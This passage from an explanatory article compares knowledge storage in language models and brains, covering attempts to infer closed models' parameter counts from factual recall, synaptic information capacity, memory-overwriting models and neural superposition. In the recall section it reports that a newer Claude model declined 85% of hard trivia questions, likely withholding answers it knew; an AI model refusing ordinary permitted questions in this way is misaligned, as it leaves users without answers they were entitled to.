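Other results from the same study suggest that exposure matters. On a subset of 78 questions, views of an entity's English Wikipedia page correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. For the best-known places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. Thousands of texts mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened.

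### Can recall reveal a model's size?

Bojie Li also used the fitted line in reverse, to estimate the sizes of commercial models whose developers don't publish them. The counting limit sets only a very low minimum size for a model that knows the answers to these questions. A founding year carries about 9 bits, so 1,400 such answers contain about 12,600 bits, which would fit in about 6,300 parameters at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter. Any larger estimate requires assuming that the questions represent a much bigger body of knowledge, and that the commercial model learned it in roughly the same way as the models whose sizes are published.

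That assumption can fail when models are trained on different data. Repeating reference works more often, or filtering out obscure pages, changes a model's score without changing its size.

Refusals also cause large errors in the size estimates. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the newer model declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older one. Taken literally, the scores would mean that the newer model was more than 20 times smaller. More likely, it withheld answers it knew, although the test cannot show how many. Letting a model reason before it answers can raise the estimate instead. Reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17 points, equivalent to a 12-fold increase in size, although the weights were the same.

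Even without these problems, the estimates are rough. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Few published models are large enough to check the line at such large sizes.

The first version of the study estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, repeated the analysis and found two problems. The first version penalised wrong answers, but its code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This helped small models most, because they gave more wrong answers, and it made the estimates for large models too high. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers. Correcting both problems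 reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, a figure that Sturb and LawrenceC don't consider reliable. The finding that recall hardly improves over time at a fixed size held in all their checks.

Bojie Li accepted the criticism, and the current version uses the simpler scoring and leaves out 89 doubtful questions. In the reply, Li listed estimates of GPT-5.5's size under different scoring rules and comparison models. The estimates ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li concluded that the method cannot yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

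## How much information can a synapse hold, and how much can a network of synapses recall?

The size of a synapse in the rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, may be able to carry 4 to 5 bits. This estimate is based on how many synapse sizes researchers could distinguish in electron microscope images. It isn't directly comparable to the 2 to 4 bits per parameter that language models store, which researchers measured by testing what the models could reproduce. Estimates of how much synapses can recall come mainly from mathematical models, in which the main problem is that new memories overwrite old ones.

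### Estimating strength from size

Excitatory neurons in the cortex and hippocampus usually connect at spines, tiny bulges on the branches (dendrites) where a neuron receives signals from another neuron's axon. A larger spine head tends to come with a larger contact area, more receptors, and more packets of transmitter ready for release from the axon, all of which go with a stronger synapse. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* (2026) confirmed the link between size and strength in living animals, and found that larger spines last longer. The match is imperfect, as *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* points out, so size is only an approximate measure of strength.

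*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) examined pairs of synapses that one axon had made on the same dendrite, to find out how precisely experience sets a synapse's size. Both synapses in a pair have been exposed to the same activity, so a perfectly precise learning process should give them the same size. The team found 17 suitable pairs in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, from three adult rats. Ten pairs came from one block of tissue measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, which contained 287 complete spines.

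The spines in a pair were nearly identical. The standard deviation of their head volumes was typically 8.3% of their mean. For spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, the figure was 39%, and these spines were no more alike than spines paired at random.

Head volumes ranged over a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many sizes fit into that range if an observer must be able to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common standard in perception research:

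number of sizes = ln 60 / ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) = 26.3

The 1.015 comes from the 69% standard, which gives 26 sizes. Choosing among them takes 4.7 bits. A stricter standard of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the ten pairs and 288 spines from the block of tissue. They sorted the spines by size into bins, each just wide enough to cover the typical difference within a pair, and counted 24 occupied bins. If all 24 were equally common, a spine's size would carry 4.59 bits. Because some were more common than others, the entropy was only 4.1 bits.

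The new method is less sensitive to extreme values. Adding one very large spine from an older dataset raises its count from 24 sizes to 25, whereas the count from the 2015 method would rise from 26 to 39. But the new estimate still uses only ten pairs, and its standard error is 5.4 sizes. Samavat and colleagues also put the typical variation within a pair at 12% instead of 8.3%. They used a standard deviation corrected for small samples. For a pair, this correction multiplies the result by √2, which would turn 8.3% into 11.7%. With that value, the 2015 formula gives about 19 sizes, or 4.3 bits. The number of bits changes little because it depends on the logarithm of the number of sizes.

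Other measurements are lower. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* found only five distinguishable sizes, or 2 bits, in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, without stimulation to strengthen its synapses. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023) compared spines across mammalian brains and obtained 1.9 to 3.4 bits. It obtained 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus, and attributes the difference from the higher estimates to its method.

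### Why a size is not a memory

Bartol and colleagues call 4.7 bits a lower bound because better measurements might reveal finer differences. But as a measure of memory, the figure is closer to an upper limit on what synapse size alone could contribute. It corresponds to b, the number of bits in an artificial weight's number format, rather than to the bits per parameter that a trained network can recall. The models that Morris and colleagues tested had 16-bit weights but stored only about 3.6 bits per weight.

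Even as an upper limit on the information held in a synapse's size, 4.7 bits is high. It assumes that each reading identifies the right one of 26 sizes, but the 69% standard allows an error in nearly a third of comparisons between neighbouring sizes. If sizes are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and each has a random error of 8.3%, a single reading supplies about 3.6 bits, or about 3.1 if the error is 11.7%.

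Reading a synapse precisely also takes time. If a synapse releases transmitter for one in ten incoming signals, it takes about 1,300 signals for its average response to be accurate to within 8.3%. At one signal a second, that is nearly 22 minutes. Bartol and colleagues suggest that synapses average over such periods when they adjust their size. But a person can recall a name in a second, which is too short to average each synapse's responses this way, so recall must combine noisy signals from many synapses.

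Some of the information is also duplicated, because the paired synapses used to measure the precision are nearly the same size. Differences in size count as memory only if they depend on what the animal experienced. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) develops a theory of this dependence for Hebbian networks and calculates how much information single synapses, pairs and larger groups carry about the stored patterns. Applying such a measure to a brain would require knowing what the brain had stored.

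### Where the terabytes and petabytes come from

Popular figures for the brain's capacity usually come from multiplying a number of synapses by a number of bits per synapse. Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* cites estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses. The table shows the resulting capacity for three counts in that range.

| Synapses | 1 bit each | 4.7 bits each | 8 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
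| 10¹³ | 1.25 terabytes | 5.9 terabytes | 10 terabytes |
| 10¹⁴ | 12.5 terabytes | 59 terabytes | 100 terabytes |
| 10¹⁵ | 125 terabytes | 590 terabytes | 1 petabyte |

The number of synapses affects estimates of total capacity more than the number of bits per synapse. The Dish's *The Human Mind's Raw Capacity* (2012) estimates 100 terabytes by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and assigning one byte to each connection. A byte per synapse means 256 distinguishable strengths, about ten times as many as Bartol and colleagues found.

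Neatorama's *What is the Maximum Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?* (2010) quotes the psychologist Paul Reber for the often repeated figure of 2.5 petabytes, which doesn't come from this multiplication. Reber assumed a billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, so his figure works out to 20,000 bits per connection. He said that neurons combine so that each helps with many memories, and that this increases capacity exponentially. Sharing neurons among memories does increase the number of patterns a network can represent, but it cannot raise the number of stored bits above the counting limit.

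The Salk Institute announced Bartol's result in *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* (2016), and Futurism's *The Memory Capacity of Human Brain Could be 10 Times More* quotes Terry Sejnowski, one of the researchers, as putting the brain's capacity at "at least a petabyte". At 4.7 bits per synapse, a petabyte requires 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* says the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, which would hold 59 terabytes. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* repeats a similar calculation by Zheng and Meister, with 10¹⁴ synapses at about 5 bits each, and describes the result as an upper bound.

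That description fits all of these products, which assume that every synapse holds a separate piece of information, that experience put it there, and that the brain can read it. The rat measurements also come from a tiny sample of one region, and the estimates for other regions are lower.

### Why new memories overwrite old ones

Even if a brain could fill every synapse with information, it would still have to keep that information while learning more. Hopfield's 1982 model made this look easy because an old memory's contribution to the weights never shrinks. Recall in the model fails only when cross-talk from other memories grows too large.

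A group led by the physicist Daniel Amit discovered the flaw in this picture around 1990, while trying to build such a memory on a chip. Fusi (2017), in *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory*, recalls that new memories erased old ones so quickly that the chip could store practically nothing. The theory had allowed weights to grow without limit, but the strength of a real device or synapse has a maximum and a minimum. Once a synapse reaches its maximum, trying to strengthen it further has no effect, and weakening it erases part of what it had stored.

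The simplest model has S synapses, each either weak or strong. Every new memory asks for a random change at each synapse, and the synapse makes the change with probability q. Just after storage, the signal of a memory is proportional to qS, the number of synapses that changed for it. After t more memories, a given synapse has escaped further change with probability e^(−qt). The other memories add random noise of about √S. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

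q√S e^(−qt)

and it falls to 1 after ln(q√S)/q new memories.

With a million synapses and q = 1, the ratio starts at 1,000. Each new memory cuts it to 37% of its previous value, so it drops below 1 at the seventh. A billion synapses extend the lifetime to only about 10 memories, and the 10¹⁴ synapses of a human brain would extend it to only 16. The synapses are still full of information at that point, but nearly all of it concerns the last few memories.

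Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, derived the same formula and used it to estimate how long memories last. They estimated that ordinary background activity creates an opportunity for each synapse to change about once every five seconds. Memories stored with q = 1 would then last about 30 seconds in a million synapses and about a minute in a billion. Fusi and colleagues credit the underlying result to Amit and Fusi's papers of 1992 and 1994, and *The Impact of Sparse Coding on Memory Lifetimes* also credits Tsodyks.

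Making synapses more reluctant to change helps, at a price. The table applies the formula to a million synapses.

| Probability of change, q | Signal-to-noise ratio at storage | New memories before it falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 230 |
| 0.0027 | 2.7 | 368 |

The last row shows the longest lifetime this model allows, √S/e. But a memory stored this way is barely detectable even when it is new, and adding synapses doesn't make it stronger. Fusi and colleagues point out that this conflicts with experience, since recent memories are usually vivid.

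Giving each synapse more than two strengths doesn't remove the problem. According to Fusi, having m strengths can multiply a memory's lifetime by at most m². For the 26 synapse sizes that Bartol and colleagues found, that is a factor of 676, but the lifetime would still grow only with the logarithm of the number of synapses. The improvement also requires an accurate balance between strengthening and weakening, and even a small imbalance removes most of the gain. Sparse activity can also lengthen lifetimes, because a memory that involves few neurons changes few synapses.

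In these calculations, a memory counts as retained if an ideal observer who knows the strength of every relevant synapse could still detect its trace. A detectable trace is enough to recognise an experience as familiar, but recalling its content or recognising a damaged version requires a stronger signal. The lifetimes are therefore upper limits on how long a memory can be recalled.

### Synapses that work on several timescales

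A synapse can learn quickly and forget slowly if it has internal states besides its strength. In the cascade model of Fusi, Drew and Abbott, each synapse is either weak or strong, and each strength has a series of states that are progressively harder to leave. A signal to switch strength always works on a synapse in the first state, works half the time in the second, a quarter of the time in the third, and so on. A synapse that switches enters the first state of its new strength. A signal to strengthen an already strong synapse, or to weaken an already weak one, can move it further along the series.

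New memories rely mainly on synapses near the top and old ones on synapses further down. As a result, the signal in simulations fell roughly as 1/t^0.75 rather than exponentially, and the lifetime grew as S^(2/3). Fusi and colleagues illustrate this rule with lifetimes of about 14 hours for a million synapses and almost 60 days for a billion, again with one possible change every five seconds. Those figures leave out a constant that Fusi and colleagues fitted. With that constant and 15 states per series, a million synapses retain a memory for a little over an hour, still more than 100 times as long as in the simplest model with q = 1.

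Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, found a much better design, which they explain with a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid there, and weakening it removes some. The change then spreads slowly along the row. Each successive beaker is twice as large and each successive tube half as wide, so later beakers respond more slowly. Liquid also flows back, which lets the slow beakers restore the level in the first one after new memories disturb it.

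This arrangement makes the signal fall as 1/√t, which is about as slowly as possible. A synapse's strength is the sum of all its past changes, each reduced according to its age, and its variance is the sum of the squares of those reduced changes. If changes fade as 1/√t, their squares fade as 1/t, and the total over a million memories is only about 14. If changes faded as 1/t^0.25, the total would be about 2,000 and would keep growing quickly, so the strength would soon reach its limits.

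The design needs few beakers. With m beakers, the longest timescale is about 2^(2m+1) memories, so each additional beaker makes it four times longer. If one new memory arrives every minute, for example, the longest timescale is about four years with ten beakers and about 64 years with twelve.

The next table, based on Fusi's review, compares how memory capacity grows with the number of synapses in each model. It leaves out constants, so it doesn't give actual numbers of memories.

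| Type of synapse | Signal-to-noise ratio at storage | Later decline of the signal | Memories retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited strength | Falls as memories accumulate | None, but noise grows | S |
| Two strengths, q near 1 | √S | Exponential | ln S |
| Two strengths, smallest useful q | Constant | Exponential | √S |
| m strengths | √S/m | Exponential | m² ln S |
| Cascade | √S/ln S | About 1/t | √S/ln S |
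| Benna and Fusi | √(S/ln S) | About 1/√t | S/ln S |

For 10¹⁴ synapses, Benna and Fusi estimate that their design could retain almost 10 million times as many memories as earlier models with limited strengths. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* notes that Benna and Fusi also proved an upper bound for every synapse with a limited range. With S synapses, a memory's signal-to-noise ratio is at most of order √(S/t) after t other memories have been stored. The memory therefore becomes undetectable after at most about S others, or about S/100 if recall needs a ratio of 10 instead of 1.

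The additional memories require more storage inside each synapse. In one simulation, Benna and Fusi gave each synapse ten internal variables with 40 levels each. Fully describing such a synapse's state takes up to 53 bits, only 5.3 of which describe its strength. The slower variables worked almost as well with fewer levels, and the slowest needed only two. If real synapses work this way, spine size reflects only part of the information they hold, and it is harder to justify comparing a synapse to one parameter of a language model.

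Groups of molecules within a synapse are a plausible candidate for the slow variables. A molecule of CaMKII, a protein that helps set the strength of a synapse, lasts only about 30 hours, but a group of them could preserve a state for much longer. In models Fusi describes, a newly made molecule switches on if most of the others are on and stays off if most are off. Slow storage could also be in another part of the brain. In *Efficient Partitioning of Memory Systems and Its Importance for Memory Consolidation*, Roxin and Fusi (2013) showed that moving memories through a series of regions, each less changeable than the last, extends their lifetime in proportion to the number of regions.

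None of this proves that the brain uses Benna and Fusi's design. Their model reproduces some known effects, such as better retention when repetitions are suitably spaced, but other models could too. Its performance also drops sharply if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. Benna and Fusi proposed a direct test, in which an experimenter strengthens and weakens a synapse about 1,000 times in random order and measures how long its strength stays correlated with earlier values. They predict that the correlation will fall in proportion to the logarithm of elapsed time.

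### Silent synapses in the cerebellum

Purkinje cells let researchers compare measured synaptic strengths with a theory of storage. These large neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. They receive inputs through parallel fibres, and a separate climbing fibre is thought to signal errors. Theorists therefore treat a Purkinje cell as a perceptron that learns which inputs to respond to.

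The synapses from parallel fibres are excitatory, so their weights cannot be negative. When learning would push a weight below zero, it stops at zero. As a cell stores more associations, it has less freedom in choosing its weights, and near the storage limit the best weights include many that are exactly zero. In 2004, Brunel and colleagues compared this prediction with recordings from Purkinje cells and concluded that the two agreed. Many of the synapses were silent, with no measurable effect on the cell. In *Optimal Properties of Analog Perceptrons with Excitatory Weights*, Clopath and Brunel (2013) found that the prediction also holds when the cell's output varies continuously instead of being a yes or a no.

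In this theory, a silent synapse's zero weight helps produce the right answers, just as a large weight does. The synapse could also become active again if the cell had to learn something new.

The agreement supports the idea that Purkinje cells store close to as much as they can, but it doesn't prove it. The model in *Silent Synapses, LTP, and the Indirect Parallel-Fibre Pathway* (Porrill and Dean, 2008) starts from different assumptions and also produces many tiny weights. In it, the cell learns to weight each fibre according to that fibre's mixture of signal and noise, which leaves most fibres with very little weight. *Energy Efficient Sparse Connectivity from Imbalanced Synaptic Plasticity Rules* describes a related learning problem in which one way of choosing the weights left about half of them at zero, however many memories the network held. A large share of silent synapses therefore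 shows how close a cell is to its storage limit only if the assumed model is right.

The limit also depends on the task. *Optimal learning with excitatory and inhibitory synapses* (Ingrosso, 2020) calculated a capacity of 0.5 associations per synapse for continuously varying signals, whatever the mix of excitatory and inhibitory synapses. The capacity of the unrestricted perceptron with yes-or-no answers is 2 associations per synapse. In *Storage of Correlated Patterns in Standard and Bistable Purkinje Cell Models*, capacity rose when successive inputs and outputs were similar, as they would be during a smooth movement.

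### Storing information in the choice of connections

Spines appear and disappear throughout life, so a brain can change which neurons are connected as well as how strongly. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 others within reach and room for synapses with 1,000 of them. Specifying which 1,000 it connects to takes about 4,700 bits, or 4.7 bits per synapse, which happens to equal Bartol's figure for synapse size. If it connected to half of the neurons within reach, specifying which half would take only 2 bits per synapse. Rewiring could roughly double the capacity in the terabyte calculations, provided that experience determines the connections and every combination is possible.

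In *Statistical traces of long-term memories stored in strengths and patterns*, Stepanyants and Escobar (2011) looked for signs that brains store information in both the strengths and the patterns of synaptic connections. They analysed 166 distributions of spine length and head volume from mice, rats, monkeys and humans. Their theory assigns each spine a cost based on its shape, and a single cost function fitted all the data. They concluded that the number of spines in different areas of the cortex is nearly optimal for storing memories. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the statistics of spine shapes, not from watching a memory form.

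An axon can also make several synapses with the same neuron. In *Parallel synapses with transmission nonlinearities enhance neuronal classification capacity*, a model neuron with 1,000 input axons learned to classify 16,000 patterns, eight times as many as a perceptron with one weight per axon could. Each axon needed only a few synapses, but they had to respond to different levels of input, so each synapse had an adjustable threshold as well as a strength. Two synapses that always responded identically would act as one stronger synapse and add no capacity.

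Adding the bits from rewiring to the bits from strength can count some information twice. A silent synapse and a missing one have the same effect on the receiving neuron, so a calculation that includes zero as a possible strength already counts some of the information in the choice of connections.

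## Do brains represent features and memories in overlapping groups of neurons?

Synapses hold memories between uses, but while an animal perceives or recalls something, its neurons' firing carries the information. The groups of neurons that represent different concepts and memories overlap. Some neurons respond to several people, for example, and two memories can share neurons. But superposition also requires a population of neurons to represent more features than it has dimensions, and the best-known recordings don't establish that this happens.

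### What would count as superposition in a brain

The firing rates of n neurons form a point in n-dimensional space, just as a layer's activations do. To demonstrate superposition, researchers would have to find more than n features represented by those neurons, show that the features' directions overlap, and recover each feature's value from the same neurons. Finding neurons that respond to several features is not enough, since a neuron can do this even when the features' directions don't overlap.

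Such a test is much harder in a brain than in an artificial network. Researchers can read every neuron in a network's layer, but they usually record only a small sample of the neurons in a brain region. Finding 500 features in the activity of 100 recorded neurons would not show superposition if those neurons belonged to a population of a million. A brain region also lacks the sharp boundary of a layer, so it is not obvious which neurons to count.

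### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory, respond to combinations of conditions. For example, a neuron might respond to a certain object only if the animal saw it first and will have to recognise it later. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied it in 237 neurons from two monkeys, and Shi and colleagues compare the results with superposition. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember them for either a recognition test or a recall test. There were 24 conditions, given four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tests.

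Mixed selectivity lets a simple readout make more distinctions. Suppose a readout should respond when exactly one of two conditions, a and b, is true. If one neuron responds to a and another to b, no weighted sum of their responses is always higher when exactly one condition is true than when both or neither are. If a third neuron responds only when both are true, the readout can add the first two neurons' responses and subtract twice the third's.

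The 24 conditions can be divided into two groups in 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these divisions a linear readout could make, and took the base-2 logarithm as the number of dimensions. The recorded activity reached the maximum of 24 only after the team added artificial neurons, which they made by swapping the object labels on recorded ones. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task produced fewer than 8 dimensions. The number of dimensions in the recorded activity fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the recall test, which suggests that dimensionality matters for behaviour.

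These neurons spread three task variables over up to 24 dimensions, whereas superposition fits many features into few dimensions. Mixing can make the original variables harder to recover. Shi and colleagues describe calculations by Orhan and Ma (2015) in which one form of mixing reduced accuracy more than a 50% cut in the strength of the neurons' responses did. The amount of mixed selectivity also varies between studies. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only a limited amount in both areas.

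### Concept cells

Some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, respond to very different pictures of one person or place. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings of these neurons in eight patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In each test session, a patient saw about 89 images, including several views of each of about 14 people, animals, buildings or objects.

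The electrodes picked up 993 units, which were either single neurons or small clusters that the team could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and each responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures shown. Fifty-one responded selectively to different pictures of the same person or thing. One fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

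These concept cells resemble the hypothetical "grandmother cell", which would respond only to one's grandmother. But eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things, and *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. Quian Quiroga and colleagues argue that more such overlaps probably went unseen. They could show each patient only a tiny share of the things the patient knew, so if a cell responded to only one thing, they would have been very lucky to show it. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a group of cells, rather than a single cell, represents each concept, and a picture or a name activates part of the group, which then activates the rest.

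Such groups can overlap without superposition, as a calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows. Suppose a person can recognise 30,000 concepts (people, places and things), and each activates one neuron in 200 in a population of 10 million. Each concept then activates 50,000 neurons, and each neuron responds to 150 concepts. Two random concepts share about 250 neurons, or 0.5% of each group. The population has more than 300 neurons per concept, so it does not need superposition to represent them all.

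Brains may also produce highly selective cells easily. Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov (2020) argue in *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells* that these cells are very likely to exist in structures such as the hippocampus, because high-dimensional patterns are easy to separate. The low overlap between random directions that makes superposition possible also lets one neuron respond to a pattern and ignore most others.

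### How many dimensions does visual cortex use?

Researchers can use principal component analysis to estimate how many dimensions a population of neurons uses. This method finds the direction along which activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. Stringer and colleagues applied a version of it to about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at 2,800 images. They report in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) that the variance along the nth direction fell in proportion to 1/n. At that rate, directions 101 to 1,000 together account for about as much variance as directions 11 to 100, so keeping only the strongest directions leaves out much of the variance.

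*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalysed the data with a different method and found about 150 dimensions. With only 32 of the images, it found about 15, so the estimate depends on how varied the images are. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* points out that noise is another difficulty, especially when an experiment has more neurons than trials. In people, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found a power law that extended over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions. Many of these dimensions were shared between individuals.

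A large number of dimensions is not evidence of superposition. The activity of n neurons can vary in at most n directions, however many features they represent. If the activity of 10,000 neurons occupied only 150 dimensions, it could represent 100 features at right angles or 1,000 overlapping features. The 1,000 features would be in superposition even though there were ten neurons for each. Researchers therefore need to compare the number of features with both the number of neurons and the number of dimensions in use.

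How densely neurons fire also doesn't show whether the brain uses superposition. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes visual neurons as distributed rather than strongly sparse, with some responding to a large fraction of natural images. This is compatible with superposition, which requires only that few features be active at once. If each feature activates many neurons, a few active features can activate much of the population.

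The same work studied neurons that respond strongly to one visual feature and fall below their usual activity for another. This pattern resembles the opposite pairs of features in toy models. It shows how a neuron could represent two features, but not that the population represents more features than it has dimensions.

### Spreading signals over more cells

Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1996 that visual cortex uses a sparse code. Their model describes a small piece of an image as a sum of learned patterns, each multiplied by the activity of one neuron:

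image = a_1 φ_1 + a_2 φ_2 + ... + a_F φ_F

Training on nature photographs minimised the error in the reconstructed image plus a penalty on the neurons' activity. The learned patterns looked like short edges at different angles, similar to those that activate many cells in primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes.

The equation has the same form as the one for a layer in superposition, but the image replaces the layer's activity. The features overlap in the pixels, and each has its own neuron in the model, so the neurons correspond to a sparse autoencoder's latents. The anatomy fits this arrangement, since each human optic nerve has roughly a million fibres and primary visual cortex has more than a hundred million neurons. Researchers dispute whether real neurons fire as sparsely as the model predicts. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality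 reduction* cites a study in which natural viewing made activity sparser, but also recent recordings from mice and monkeys in which activity was not sparse.

Other circuits spread their inputs over many more cells. In the fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, about 50 types of odour-sensing channels send signals to about 2,000 cells on each side of the brain, and only around 5 to 10% of those cells respond to a typical odour. The dentate gyrus of the hippocampus has several times as many granule cells as neurons supplying its main input, and few of the granule cells are active at once. The cerebellum's granule cells make up more than half of all neurons in the human brain, and each typically receives only about four inputs.

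This expansion makes similar inputs easier to tell apart. Suppose each cell receives four random inputs and fires only if all four are active. If half the inputs are active, about 6% of cells fire. If two input patterns share a fraction s of their active inputs, a cell that fires for the first has about an s⁴ chance of firing for the second, because all four of its inputs must be among those shared.

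| Active inputs that two patterns share | Active cells that they share |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 50% | 6% |

When these patterns serve as keys in an associative memory, their lower overlap reduces cross-talk. The additional cells also give each neuron that reads them more synapses in which to store associations. But learning from one situation transfers less well to similar ones. Real circuits may also be less sparse than the theory assumes. Giovannucci and colleagues (2017) imaged granule cells in the mouse cerebellum during learning and found that the cells developed a dense representation of the learned movement.

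Pentti Kanerva designed a computer memory on a similar principle in the 1980s, called sparse distributed memory. In the standard example, an address is a list of 1,000 bits, and the memory has a million storage locations with random addresses. It works in three steps:

1. An input address activates every location whose own address differs from it in at most 451 bits. That is about one location in a thousand, or 1,000 in total.
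2. To store 1,000 bits of data, each active location adds 1 to a counter for every 1 in the data and subtracts 1 for every 0.
3. To recall the data, the memory adds up the counters of all active locations and reads each positive total as 1 and each negative total as 0.

Two random addresses share only one active location on average. When the memory recalls a bit, the right answer therefore gets 1,000 votes, while each other stored item adds about one random vote. With 10,000 items stored, the random votes have a standard deviation of only about 150, so errors are very rare. An address with some wrong bits still activates many of the right locations, so the memory can recall an item from a damaged cue.

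Each storage location holds parts of about ten items, so the items overlap heavily. But the memory gets this reliability by using a billion counters for 10 million bits of data, or 0.01 bits per counter. Kanerva pointed out that the cerebellum has a similar layout, with granule cells serving as the storage locations.

### Memories that share cells

Random groups of cells share some members by chance. If each of two memories activates a random 10% of a population, 1% of the cells will belong to both. Cai, Aharoni and colleagues (2016), in *A shared neural ensemble links distinct contextual memories encoded close in time*, found that the overlap in mice exceeds chance when two experiences are close together in time. They used head-mounted miniature microscopes to image neurons in the CA1 region of the hippocampus while mice explored three new enclosures, A, B and C. The mice explored A seven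 days before C, and B five hours before C. The cells active in B and C overlapped more than those active in A and C. Using a separate method that marked active cells genetically, the researchers found overlap above chance at five hours and close to chance at seven days.

The overlap accompanied a link in behaviour. After receiving a shock in C, mice froze as often in B as in C, although they had never been shocked in B. They froze less in A. Repeated harmless visits to B did not reduce the fear of C, so the two memories remained distinct.

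Cai and colleagues suggest that cells stay more excitable for some hours after learning, which makes them more likely to become part of the next memory. Older mice showed neither the additional overlap nor the transfer of fear. When the team used a drug to make the same cells more excitable during both experiences, fear transferred in older mice too. This is good evidence that sharing cells helps link memories. *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories formed close in time* found a similar overlap outside the hippocampus, in recordings of 4,599 neurons.

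Memories formed a week apart overlapped only about as much as chance predicts, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain this sharing. Overlap in superposition is a drawback of fitting more features into the available space, but here it appears to be useful, since events that happen close together are often related.

### Does the cortex need superposition?

The case against superposition is strongest in the hippocampus and cerebellum, where neurons are plentiful and many circuits pass their inputs to a larger number of neurons. Dedicating one neuron to each feature can also save energy. Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that such a code can use the least energy when a network has exactly as many neurons as relevant features. Their proof assumes, among other things, that activity cannot be negative and that its variance is fixed.

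For example, suppose two independent features each follow an exponential distribution with a mean and variance of 1. A neuron that represents one of them has an average squared activity of 2. A neuron that adds both and divides by √2 has the same variance, but its mean is higher, so its average squared activity is 3. Mixing the features uses 50% more energy by this measure.

The total number of neurons may be the wrong figure for much of the cortex, though, because a typical cortical neuron has thousands of incoming synapses and so receives input from thousands of neurons at most. A bundle of fibres between two regions can also be a bottleneck. In both cases, sparse features could share directions even if the brain as a whole has more than enough neurons. But the brain's noise makes small differences between overlapping directions harder to detect, which favours using several neurons for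 each feature. Superposition in the cortex is therefore plausible, especially where many signals pass through few fibres, but the evidence doesn't show that it is common.

Sparse dictionary methods, such as the autoencoders used on language models, could provide a more direct test and help researchers compare brains. Shi and colleagues describe work showing that two networks with identical features can look less alike than two that share only some, if the features point in different directions.

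Zhou and Klindt checked a related prediction in recordings from two macaques that saw 3,200 images. If individual neurons represent the true features of images, the most interpretable neurons in one animal should have the closest matches in the other. The correlations between interpretability and closeness of match were weakly positive (0.16 and 0.14) and not statistically significant. With only 110 neurons from one animal and 58 from the other, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Zhou and Klindt also compared single neurons without fitting a dictionary to the recordings, so they could not count features in superposition.

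Other researchers study artificial networks trained on brain recordings, as in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025). They would still have to show that the brain represents the network's features in the same way. A dictionary fitted directly to neurons would need careful controls too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that common scores for autoencoder latents fail to separate a trained language model from a random one. Finding more interpretable latents than neurons in a recording would therefore not be enough to demonstrate superposition. The latents would also have to reappear in new recordings and predict what happens when an experimenter stimulates or silences the neurons involved.

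## How much do people remember, and how does that compare with a language model?

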